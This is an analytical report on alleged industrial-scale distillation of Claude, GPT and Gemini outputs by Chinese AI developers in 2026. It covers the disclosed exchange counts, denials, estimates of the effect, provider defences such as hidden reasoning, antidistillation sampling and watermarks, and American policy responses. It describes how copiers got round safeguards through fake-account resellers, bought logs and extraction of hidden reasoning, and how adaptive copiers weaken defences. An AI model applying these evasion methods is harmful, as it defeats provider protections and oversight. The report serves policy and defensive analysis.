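Anthropic published its first figures in February 2026, attributing 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. It also outlined how it had identified the companies. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched request data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's traffic fitted the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

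According to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Anthropic in June accused operators linked to Alibaba of using more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct another 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. In a letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic called this the largest known attack of its kind on its models (*Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, 2026).

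By September the figures were much larger. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days. It also named Zhipu, Xiaomi and SenseTime. The developers mostly reached Claude through resellers that ran networks of fake accounts, and SenseTime bought logs of other people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic also wrote that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, shown them Claude's answers and kept copies for training.

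The two Alibaba figures imply that its traffic more than tripled after 5 June, from about 0.6 million exchanges a day to at least 2.2 million, but Anthropic may just have become better at recognising it.

OpenAI told a House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had written software to collect American models' outputs for distillation, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. Google reported similar attempts on its Gemini models. In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation, active since early July, to extract reasoning that its models normally hide. OpenAI linked part of the operation to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence for this, as Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

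The NSA, CISA and FBI have made a stronger claim than the companies. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes distillation as the core of Chinese developers' strategy. The agencies based this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, and gave no measurement of how much the collected text improved any model.

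Outsiders can't check most of this, because only the providers can see the traffic. In Senate testimony in April, the AI policy researcher Toner (2026) described Anthropic's 16 million exchanges only as ones the company had judged to be distillation attempts. Shared resellers also make it harder to tell the companies apart. Anthropic found that some accounts in Alibaba's pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The American companies have lobbied instead of suing, so no court has tested their evidence. A Chinese compliance specialist quoted in Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) attributed this to the lack of a clear legal definition of distillation in either China or the United States.

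### What the accused companies have said

The accused companies have said little beyond DeepSeek's denial that R1 copied OpenAI's reasoning examples. Chen and Zhang (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba didn't respond to a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. They quoted Tian Feng, a former SenseTime research director, who said that distillation is common throughout the industry and that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder".

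In July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models, including Claude Fable 5, to build Kimi K3. The company's best-known reply came from an employee, Randy Xian, who answered that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quoted outside experts who called the accusation reckless, partly because nobody holds copyright in a model's output. That legal argument does not establish what Moonshot trained on.

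Chinese regulators took a similar position in private when American officials raised the issue in Chengdu in July. According to Reuters, the regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

### How much text the developers collected

Interconnects' estimate of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange is reasonable for long reasoning traces. It is probably too high for agent work, where one task takes many exchanges and each may add only about 1,000 new tokens. The table uses both assumptions.

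| Developer and period in 2026 | Exchanges | Billions of tokens, at 1,000 each | Billions of tokens, at 10,000–25,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, disclosed in February | 150,000 | 0.15 | 1.5–3.8 |
| Moonshot, disclosed in February | 3.4 million | 3.4 | 34–85 |
| MiniMax, disclosed in February | 13 million | 13 | 130–325 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 29 | 290–720 |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 151 | 1,500–3,800 |
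| Moonshot, May to July | 23 million | 23 | 230–580 |
| DeepSeek, 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 12 | 120–300 |
| Zhipu, 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 3.4 | 34–85 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 0.4 | 4–10 |

Even under the lower assumption, Moonshot's traffic from May to July contained slightly more text than Olmo 3's 20-billion-token SFT set, and Alibaba's contained more than seven times as much. Under the higher assumption, Alibaba collected about as much text as the K2 Team used for midtraining.

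Some of this text never became training data. According to Anthropic, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already extracted. Interconnects describes most distillation this way, with a developer using many tokens to get a few good ones. Some of the requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed on came from ordinary customers, and Anthropic could establish only that Moonshot had saved a portion of the answers. The counts are too low in one respect, because they leave out logs that developers bought and anything they collected from other companies' models.

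Most of these developers therefore collected enough text for a full supervised fine-tuning stage. But Thinking Machines Lab found that returns diminish, so Alibaba, with seven times as much text as Moonshot, would not have gained seven times as much from it.

### What Chinese documents show

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found evidence independent of the accusers. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write non-Chinese training material for smaller Qwen models. A February 2026 paper, written partly by the food-delivery company Meituan, used GPT-4o's plans to teach a small model to coordinate programming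 agents.

These papers show that Chinese researchers use outputs from American models openly and for many purposes. But the amounts are tiny next to the million or so prompts in a modern SFT set, and none of the three projects produced a flagship model. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

*Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) reviews dozens of Chinese papers for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank. Its summary calls distillation essential to the rise of Chinese models, but its conclusion calls the role of distillation important and "not decisive". The reviewed papers better support the conclusion. Many come from universities and military institutes, and because of publication delays, they mostly describe experiments on models from 2023 and 2024.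 In one, members of a military unit distilled GPT-3.5 into small models that summarise computer code. Such papers are good evidence of military interest, but not of how DeepSeek or Moonshot trained their flagship models.

### The case for a large effect

The developers' behaviour suggests that they valued Claude's outputs highly. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, and when Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another. However, developers might go to this trouble only because the outputs are much cheaper than the alternatives.

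Anthropic also cites its own research, which found that distillation can bring significant gains in coding, reasoning and agent work with fewer exchanges than these developers collected. It also found that a distilled model can become more capable in biology or cybersecurity even when the exchanges barely mention those subjects. If this is right, a developer that collects reasoning about ordinary programming can also improve its model in other subjects. That would fit the experiments in which teachers helped students manage their reasoning, even on problems the teachers got wrong.

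But Anthropic gives no figures for these gains and doesn't say what it compared the distilled models with. A base model with no reasoning data would improve a lot with almost any competent teacher. Followers can already learn from open-weight teachers, so the relevant question is how much Claude adds beyond them. The comparison of 11 teachers by Yang, Lai and colleagues showed that a stronger or more famous teacher doesn't guarantee a large gain.

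An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. None of the three gave a measurement. Just Security, which favours sanctions against the developers, acknowledges that the gain in ability is "difficult to measure from the outside".

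### The case for a modest effect

Nathan Lambert agrees that teacher data matters, but mostly at one stage. Lambert says developers use it in midtraining and SFT to get a model started on a way of reasoning. They then generate more SFT data, often from their own model, filter it, and run extensive reinforcement learning. As reinforcement learning has grown, it has contributed more of the final performance, so Lambert thinks distillation matters less than it used to.

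He expects the benefit to be largest when a developer enters a new field. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American labs are far ahead. A follower could collect a frontier model's answers to such problems and train on them before starting reinforcement learning. Interconnects makes the same exception for skills that a developer has no training pipeline for, where quickly collecting frontier outputs can bring a massive improvement. A follower could therefore gain little from frontier outputs on average but still depend heavily on them in its newest areas.

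Beren Millidge, who works at the AI company Zyphra, compares teacher models with human experts. American labs pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor to have specialists solve problems and write down their reasoning. Chinese labs, he argues, get similar material from American models and from each other because it is far cheaper and easier. China has plenty of specialists who could write it instead. Without any outside reasoning, a developer could have its model attempt each problem many times and train on the correct attempts. Millidge says this works but wastes some computing. He points to R1-Zero as proof that a model can learn to reason without a teacher's examples. Zyphra also distils other companies' models, so he has a stake in the argument.

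Replacing model outputs with human expert data may take longer than Millidge suggests. The investor Kevin Xu visited most of the leading Chinese labs in 2026 and wrote in the newsletter Interconnected that China has no full-fledged industry supplying expert data to AI developers. One team told his group that it had tried Chinese vendors and found their work too poor to use. Xu thinks such an industry would grow quickly if developers needed it, since it takes little capital or technology. He also thought that labs inside large companies would need distillation less than independent labs, because they can use data from the rest of the business. Anthropic later accused Alibaba, the largest company on its list, of collecting the most Claude outputs. Alibaba may not have needed those outputs, but it evidently collected them despite having plenty of other data.

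### Whether teacher data can drive reinforcement learning

The strongest evidence that follower companies collected too few exchanges to matter is DeepSeek's total of 150,000. Ma and colleagues needed more attempts than that for a single subject, so DeepSeek's exchanges were hardly enough to grade one modest run. Interconnects judged their effect on DeepSeek's next model negligible. But by July, according to Anthropic, DeepSeek was collecting 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks, so size is no longer a reason to dismiss the effect for that company.

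A better argument is that no amount of another model's text can replace the attempts a model has to make for itself in reinforcement learning. Even a trillion tokens of Claude's output wouldn't spare a developer the cost of this stage.

Claude can still contribute to reinforcement learning indirectly. Anthropic reported that Zhipu had Claude write tasks, solutions and tests and judge other models' answers, that Xiaomi used it to rebuild developers' working environments from logs, and that Alibaba used it to help create training environments. Millidge says the bottleneck in reinforcement learning is the variety of the environments and how hard they are to cheat. Claude was helping to make such environments, which weakens his claim that losing access to American models would hardly affect reinforcement learning. But this is mostly ordinary programming help, and a developer could get much of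 it from an open-weight model.

### Models that call themselves Claude

Cheung describes a study in which a team led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences used special prompts to get past Chinese models' trained answers about their identity. Qwen-Max called itself Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 said OpenAI had created it. Lambert's explanation is that a model trained to predict the next token picks up phrases that appear often in its teacher's text.

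When a model identifies itself as another company's, that is reasonable evidence that it trained on some text from that company, but it doesn't show how much. A few thousand examples might be enough to teach a model one sentence about itself, and DeepSeek's base model was trained on ordinary web pages that included answers from OpenAI's models. Developers can also delete sentences that name the other model before training, so a model that gives the right name may have learned just as much from Claude.

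Anthropic reported in September that Moonshot had passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days. A customer who saw "Kimi" call itself Claude in that period may have been talking to Claude. Such answers are better evidence when they come from downloaded weights, because no company can swap in another model.

### Teachers that came out too late

Release dates give a firmer test, because a developer can't collect outputs from a model that isn't available. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to be used in training Kimi K3 or Zhipu's GLM-5.2. Xian's figure of 15 days is slightly too low, because Anthropic first launched Fable on 9 June and withdrew it three days later under American export controls. Even so, Moonshot had access to Fable only for those few days and two weeks in July before K3 came out. In that time it could have trained on a small set of Fable's answers,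 but it could hardly have rebuilt a large model around them.

The security agencies nevertheless wrote that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. In a report from the same month, Anthropic described Moonshot's campaign as targeting older Opus models. The report mentions only one distillation case involving Fable, apparently Zhipu's abandoned attempt to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills.

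The agencies' list of DeepSeek's teachers has a similar problem. They wrote that DeepSeek had distilled GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek had released both models by January 2025, and those three teachers came out in August or September that year. Later updates to R1 and V3 might explain some of the other models listed, but not these three, because the agencies say the activity ended in mid-2025. The agencies also list gpt-oss-20b among Moonshot's teachers, although OpenAI lets anyone download it.

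These errors weaken the agencies' account of particular models, but they don't clear the companies. If Moonshot trained on Claude's outputs, those outputs more likely came from Opus. Anthropic says Moonshot had been collecting Claude's outputs since before February.

### Followers that beat the alleged teacher

According to DeepSeek's paper on R1, the model slightly outscored o1, the OpenAI model it had supposedly copied, on the 2024 AIME (79.8 to 79.2) and MATH-500 (97.3 to 96.4), but trailed it on GPQA (71.5 to 75.7). Some people take a follower's lead on such tests as proof that it wasn't trained on the stronger model's outputs.

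A follower's lead over its teacher shows that something besides copying contributed to it, but not whether the follower would have got there without the teacher. A follower can pass its teacher with further reinforcement learning, as Skywork's model passed R1 in competition maths. Interconnects gives an example from inside Anthropic, where the mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Opus. It attributes much of that lead to good distillation from unreleased versions of Opus. R1's margins over o1 on the maths tests were also small, at under a point.

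### Why converging scores don't settle the cause

In *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank that wants stronger protection for American models, illustrates the threat from distillation by comparing the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines more than 50 benchmarks. The American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then rose to about 9 by November 2025. In a later comparison, Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158.

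SCSP itself warns that convergence "does not establish causation". The timing doesn't clearly point to distillation as the cause either. The agencies date the campaigns from late 2024, after most of the fall in the lead had already happened. The lead then grew in 2025, when they say several of the companies were distilling heavily. Earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed, and American labs may have sped up in 2025, so the timing doesn't rule out an effect from the campaigns.

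The more basic problem is that the scores don't show how K3 would have done without American outputs. It was 5 points behind Fable, and without those outputs it might have been 6 points behind or 20. Better engineering, more chips, published research and learning from other Chinese models could also have narrowed the gap. Interconnects adds that Chinese labs approach benchmarks differently from American ones, which makes their models look somewhat closer to the frontier than they are. Epoch AI's estimate that distillation shrinks a tenfold computing gap severalfold is also a low-confidence guess about how models would compare without it.

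### An experiment that could measure the effect

A developer could measure the effect of frontier outputs by training several copies of one base model that differ only in the source of their SFT responses. Every copy would get the same prompts and the same amount of reinforcement learning afterwards.

| Copy | Who writes the SFT answers | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| A | A closed frontier model | |
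| B | The best open-weight model | A minus B: what the closed frontier adds |
| C | The developer's own earlier model, keeping correct answers | B minus C: what an outside open teacher adds |
| D | Nobody, so reinforcement learning starts from the base model | C minus D: what any starting examples add |

The developer would test the copies before and after reinforcement learning. If A led B by ten points after SFT but by only one point after reinforcement learning, Lambert would be right that most of the teacher's contribution disappears. The developer would then continue training C until it matched A. If C caught up, the developer could do without a frontier teacher by using that extra computing. If C levelled off below A however long it trained, the developer would depend on the frontier in a stronger sense, because it would need the frontier to keep improving its own model.

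The tests would have to include fields where the frontier is far ahead, such as CritPt, as well as the maths and coding that followers already do well. The developer would also need several runs of each copy, because identical runs often differ by a few points. Even copy D would be trained on some reasoning from other models, since web pages have contained it for years. Microsoft recently made a point of training a model to reason without outside traces, but Millidge doubts, for the same reason, that it removed all of them from its data.

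The accused developers could run this experiment with what they have already collected. Anthropic could run it too, with Claude as the teacher and an open-weight base model as the student, and its internal research may already cover part of it. Outsiders may get a rougher test by watching the followers' next models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that the company's new defences had cut the data harvested from Claude by 90 to 99%. If American outputs were the core of the followers' progress, their next models should improve noticeably more slowly. But the followers still have the text they collected earlier and can turn to other teachers, so steady progress would not prove that Claude's outputs had never mattered.

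## How providers try to stop others from training on their outputs

A provider sells its model's answers but can't see what customers do with them. It can turn away customers it suspects, put less information into the answers, or look for signs that a rival's model was trained on them. All of these measures also affect honest customers, who send most of the requests.

### Contracts, bans and traffic monitoring

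Contract terms against training competing models cost the provider almost nothing, but they don't stop a copier from receiving the same text as everyone else. They give the provider grounds to close an account or sue, but only against people who accepted them. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought logs of other people's conversations with Claude, so it didn't need an account to get the text. A university or start-up that obeys the terms gives up a cheap source of training data that less scrupulous competitors still use.

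Regional bans and identity checks make access slower and more expensive. Anthropic extends its ban on sales in China to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. It has also tightened its checks on educational accounts and on its programmes for security researchers and start-ups, which people had most often abused to set up fake accounts. Resellers have used fake accounts to get around such barriers, and one network ran more than 20,000 of them at once. The ban also shuts out people in China who have no interest in training a model.

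Monitoring is hard because a single request from someone copying a model looks like any other. Anthropic searches for patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, all aimed at the same narrow ability. In DeepSeek's case, the accounts also shared payment methods and synchronized their requests. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution compared the task to looking for "needles in an enormous haystack" (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). Resellers make detection harder by mixing copiers' requests with those of ordinary customers. An honest company that sends the same kind of request thousands of times a day produces some of the same signs, so it could be wrongly cut off from a service it depends on.

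*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes more safeguards that Anthropic added in October: "preserved thinking", which restricts customers from changing the history of a conversation, and stronger isolation between models. Preserved thinking presumably also restricts developers who edit long conversations for ordinary reasons, such as to shorten them.

In an early estimate, Anthropic said its new defences cut harvesting by 90 to 99%, a much larger effect than most laboratory tests have found for any change to the output text itself. But the company can count only the harvesting it detects, so if a copier switched to a route it hadn't noticed, Anthropic would count that as a reduction.

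### Hiding the reasoning

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested what happens when a provider changes or withholds parts of its answers. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered 10,000 prompts in maths, programming and general instructions. Jiang altered the answers in nine ways and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on each version. The table shows four of the nine, with the fine-tuned models' scores on MATH-500 and on HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python problems. The last column is the maths score a customer would get from the altered answers.

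| What the student trained on | Student, maths | Student, programming | Teacher, maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no distillation) | 68.4 | 94.5 | |
| The teacher's unaltered answers | 67.8 | 91.5 | 78.4 |
| Answers completely reworded by another model | 69.4 | 90.2 | 72.2 |
| Answers with 30% deliberately wrong | 66.6 | 93.9 | 60.0 |
| Answers cut off after 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 68.2 |
| Final answers without the working | 31.4 | 93.9 | 12.6 |

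The student scored 68.4% in maths before distillation and 67.8% after distillation without any defence, so it had gained nothing in maths that a defence could take away. Removing the working from the teacher's answers cut the score to 31.4%, which makes this look like the only defence that protects the teacher. But training on bare answers damaged a model that was already competent, probably by teaching it to skip the steps. A copier who saw that result would keep the original model.

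The same baseline weakens Jiang's conclusion that the other defences fail. Hardly any learning took place, so the experiment can't show that rewording fails to block it.

The teacher's 12.6% is also odd, because removing the working from a correct solution should leave a correct answer. Jiang removed it after the teacher had finished, using software that searched the text for markers such as "the answer is". The software probably often kept the wrong piece of text, which the student then trained on. Jiang treats the drop as the accuracy customers would lose if providers hid the reasoning, but a real provider lets its model reason in full and then shows only the result. Its customers get the same accuracy but can't check how the model reached its answer.

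In *The Distillation Game* (2026), Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues started with a student with more room to improve, Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. It solved 0.8% of the school word problems in GSM8K before training. They trained it on questions with final answers only, and then on solutions from several teachers.

| What the student trained on | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH (competition maths) |
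|---|---|---|
| Questions and final answers | 3.4 | 11.3 |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash | 51.8 | 12.1 |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6 | 16.3 |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8 | 14.8 |
| Traces from DeepSeek's open 7B student model | about 57 | 15.2 |

Training on the commercial models' traces gave the student a GSM8K score about 50 points higher than training on final answers. Summaries helped less than full traces but still helped considerably, and answers alone generally helped least. A provider that replaces its traces with summaries therefore makes copying less effective but doesn't prevent it. On MATH the traces added only one to five points, presumably because a student this small can't learn to solve many competition problems from a few thousand examples.

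The huge gain on GSM8K also calls for caution, because a score below 1% on school problems suggests that the untrained model mostly failed to produce an answer in the expected form, which any competent teacher can fix. DeepSeek's small open-weight model, which anyone can download, taught the student about as well as the three commercial models did, so hiding the commercial models' reasoning would not have hindered the copier on these problems. Hiding it may matter more for problems that only frontier models can solve, which these tests didn't include.

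### Changing the text itself

A provider can also show the model's reasoning but make it less useful for training. Antidistillation sampling (ADS) does this while the teacher model generates text. It estimates how much training on each possible next token would help a small stand-in student model, then makes the most helpful tokens less likely.

Allouah and colleagues propose a cheaper method, called Product-of-Experts, which blends the teacher's probabilities with those of a small model:

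$$p(a) \propto q(a)^{1-\gamma}\, s(a)^{\gamma}$$

Here $q(a)$ is the teacher's probability for token $a$, $s(a)$ is the small model's, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the defence. If only two tokens are possible, and the teacher gives the better one a probability of 90% while the small model gives it 30%, then at $\gamma = 0.65$, the setting the researchers used for GSM8K, the defence lowers the better token's probability to 55%. The resulting text reflects less of the teacher's advantage over small models, which is also what customers pay for.

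| Teacher | GSM8K: teacher | GSM8K: student | MATH: teacher | MATH: student | Time to write the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.2 | about 57 | 61.8 | 15.2 | 1× |
| ADS | 82.1 | 34 | 61.2 | 9.0 | 2.9× to 3.9× |
| Product-of-Experts | 81.6 | 39 | 60.1 | 9.0 | 1.6× to 2.3× |

On GSM8K, both defences lowered the student's score by roughly 20 points and the teacher's by five or six. The extra writing time would be a serious expense for a company that processes trillions of tokens a day. Both defences also look considerably weaker against a copier who adapts to them.

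Accuracy scores don't measure all of the damage to customers. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports that ADS can produce reasoning that switches language or contains meaningless fragments, even when the final answer is right. In one of Allouah and colleagues' examples, a solution to a problem about airplane seats broke down into the word "raid" repeated. Their own method produced more readable text, according to a Claude model that graded the traces and a human rater who did a smaller check.

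They also examined a method that rewrites the reasoning after the teacher has finished. Its developers had reported that a student's GSM8K score fell from 57.7% to 8.6% while the teacher's rose slightly, which would mean almost no loss of quality for customers. But in the training data the developers published, the rewriting had mostly deleted the reasoning, shrinking the median trace from 240 words to two.

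Deliberate errors are the hardest alteration to justify commercially. In Jiang's test, making 30% of the answers wrong lowered the teacher's maths score by 18 points and barely affected the student's, though the student got worse at open-ended conversation by about half a point on a ten-point scale. Rewording the answers instead broke some of the teacher's code.

### Fingerprints in the student

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text. In one common design, software secretly divides the vocabulary in half at each position and makes the model slightly more likely to pick from one half. A student model trained on enough of this text may pick up the same preference. *Asking Back* (2026) is one of several recent proposals for watermarks aimed at distillation.

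Suppose a provider tests a rival's model on 10,000 tokens and finds that 52% come from the favoured half. Chance would give about 5,000, typically varying by 50 either way, so a count of 5,200 or more would occur in only about one in 30,000 tests. This would be much better evidence that the rival trained on the provider's outputs than a model calling itself Claude.

A watermark can prove that a model was trained on marked text, but it can't show how much the text helped. It doesn't make the text less useful to the copier, and it should affect customers little. Jiang recommends watermarks as more promising than altering answers, but did not test them.

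### Sharing information and the White House memorandum

Resellers spread their traffic across several providers, so each company sees only part of a campaign. Anthropic says it passes technical indicators to other AI labs, cloud companies and the authorities. Companies can also share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, sharing there has remained limited because the companies aren't sure what competition law lets rivals tell each other. Its writer works for the Law Reform Institute, which has asked the government for guidance like the 2014 statement that cleared the sharing of cybersecurity information.

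On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum on distillation, NSTM-4. In it, Michael Kratsios accused organisations based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. The memorandum commits the government to sharing information with American companies about the actors and their tactics, helping companies coordinate, developing best practices with them, and exploring ways to hold the copiers accountable, but it doesn't impose any penalty. It accepts ordinary distillation as a way to make smaller models but objects to large-scale unauthorised extraction, according to LatestLY's *US Flags Industrial-scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms*. Kratsios conceded that the copies don't match the full abilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale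 espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), but said that they let foreign companies sell similar products for less.

China's Foreign Ministry called the claims groundless and a smear on the achievements of the country's AI industry. Its embassy in Washington objected to "unjustified suppression" and said China attaches great importance to intellectual property, O'Brien reported.

### Bills in Congress

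Representative Bill Huizenga's Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would add penalties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee supported it unanimously in April. The bill would give the government 180 days to identify the organisations that extract capabilities from American models and the networks that supply them with fake accounts. The government would publish their names and consider adding them to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may supply to them. The president could also choose to freeze their assets. According to Just Security, this discretion is useful because a threat the president can withdraw gives Chinese companies a reason to stop.

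Congress had not passed the bill by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged it to do so. Supporters had hoped to attach the bill to the annual defence legislation. Zhou reported in mid-October that the government had not put any Chinese model developer on the Entity List over distillation.

A newer House bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by organisations from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The institute would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from normal sharing among open-model developers, according to CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026). In November a joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recommended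 sharing more threat information and penalising illicit extraction.

In *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) summarised experts' doubts about the Huizenga bill, which relies heavily on breaches of terms of service. These terms are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time. The experts would prefer a narrower offence that combines deliberate account fraud with systematic extraction. They also want a public summary of the evidence against each company on the list, so that the government doesn't just repeat what AI companies have told it. The security agencies' claim that DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 on models released months after them is a good argument for requiring such a summary.

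Sanctions would also burden companies in the United States. Cloud companies would have to screen their customers more closely, and American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models could face awkward legal questions. Just Security considers these concerns legitimate but wants the government to act anyway, with licences and transition periods to limit the disruption.

### The proposal to allow distillation

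*Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* (Willison, 2026) quotes technology analyst Ben Thompson's proposal that Congress bar terms of service that forbid distillation, at least for American companies, and declare the collection of training data to be fair use. In return for letting others learn from their models, AI companies would be protected from copyright claims. Thompson argues that stopping distillation is nearly impossible because it consists of ordinary API requests. Willison adds that the change could help American open models compete with Chinese ones.

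Anthropic's reported cut in harvesting is some evidence that stopping it isn't "nearly impossible", though it comes from one company and is recent. The larger objection to Thompson's law is about who would pay for frontier models. Representative Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, told CyberScoop that rivals can stay six to 12 months behind American companies for 5 to 10% of the spending. Even if the true figure is higher, the law would give every American competitor whatever discount exists, and a leading company might respond by keeping its best models to itself. The benefit would also spread outside the United States, because anyone could download an American open-weight model trained on Claude's outputs.

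Thompson's plan also responds to a charge of hypocrisy. American AI companies forbid others to train on their models' text, while media organisations and artists are suing these companies for training on their work without permission or payment. Thompson's law would stop AI companies from claiming a freedom that they deny to others.

Defenders of the current rules answer that the Chinese companies used fake accounts and evaded a ban on access. That difference is real and would justify action against fraud whatever courts decide about training data. But it doesn't help a provider against a customer who signs up under its own name, pays the bill and trains a competing model, because that customer has broken only the provider's own rule.

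Anthropic also argues that copied models are unlikely to keep the safeguards against using AI to build biological weapons or attack computer systems. This is a reason to worry about copying even if the companies' own use of data was wrong. The 2023 imitators of ChatGPT did keep some of its caution, but a model can avoid toxic language and still help with a cyberattack. The argument applies to any weakly protected open model, wherever its developer is based and whether or not it learned from Claude.

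## What followers do when the strongest teachers are closed to them

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made it much harder to collect their models' outputs for training, while several Chinese developers were preparing new flagship models. This is the closest thing so far to a natural experiment on how much followers need frontier teachers. The first results appeared in a Reuters report of 26 November, published by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

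Two people told Reuters that Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. One of them partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the safeguards had slowed that company too, and Moonshot had reportedly started to distil Google's and Meta's models instead (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*).

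### Lost teachers and lost chips

Reuters reported in the same story that a second American restriction, in force since 19 November, requires data centres abroad to get a licence before they supply Chinese companies with more than a set amount of advanced American computing power. Yam News puts the threshold at about 750 H100 chips. Wani and colleagues estimate that pretraining DeepSeek-V3 on that many chips would take about four and a half months.

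Moonshot rents its computing, mostly from suppliers abroad, and expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if this rule cuts off that supply entirely. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, would then arrive around mid-2027. The warning that GLM-5.5 might slip to early 2027 or later is also about chips. Nobody in the story estimated how long the loss of Claude and GPT as teachers had delayed either company.

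The evidence that losing access to teachers slowed anyone therefore consists of two anonymous remarks, one about each company, and Zhipu's delay has other possible causes. On 21 October, the Chinese technology site 快科技 summarised leaked notes of a call with a Zhipu expert (*国产最大最强大模型GLM-5.5有望月底发布*, 2026). According to the notes, the release was due in late October or early November, and Zhipu had only recently solved some training problems. Three days before the Reuters story, *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出* (吕, 2026) reported that Zhipu's managers expected the model in December. The model has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the company's existing base model, and training a model that large can easily go wrong for reasons unrelated to Anthropic.

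Yang Haoyi, a Zhipu executive, used the messaging app WeChat to dismiss that day's stories as false, according to 快科技's *智谱GLM-5.5延期是老外造谣* (2026). The article is partisan, and its headline calls the reported delay a foreign fabrication. Yang gave no release date.

The timing also fits poorly with the idea that safeguards did most of the damage. Anthropic reported its new defences in October, and OpenAI published its results on 20 November. Attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, down from 54% against GPT-6 Astra, according to 自由時報's *OpenAI、Anthropic反蒸餾奏效 中國Kimi遭爆轉向Google、Meta模型* (2026). A developer planning to release a model in early November would have collected most of its teacher data before then, though account bans over the summer may have reduced the supply. Moonshot's release schedule can't settle the question yet, because K3 came out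 in July and K4 would not be late until the new year.

### GLM-5.4 as a stopgap

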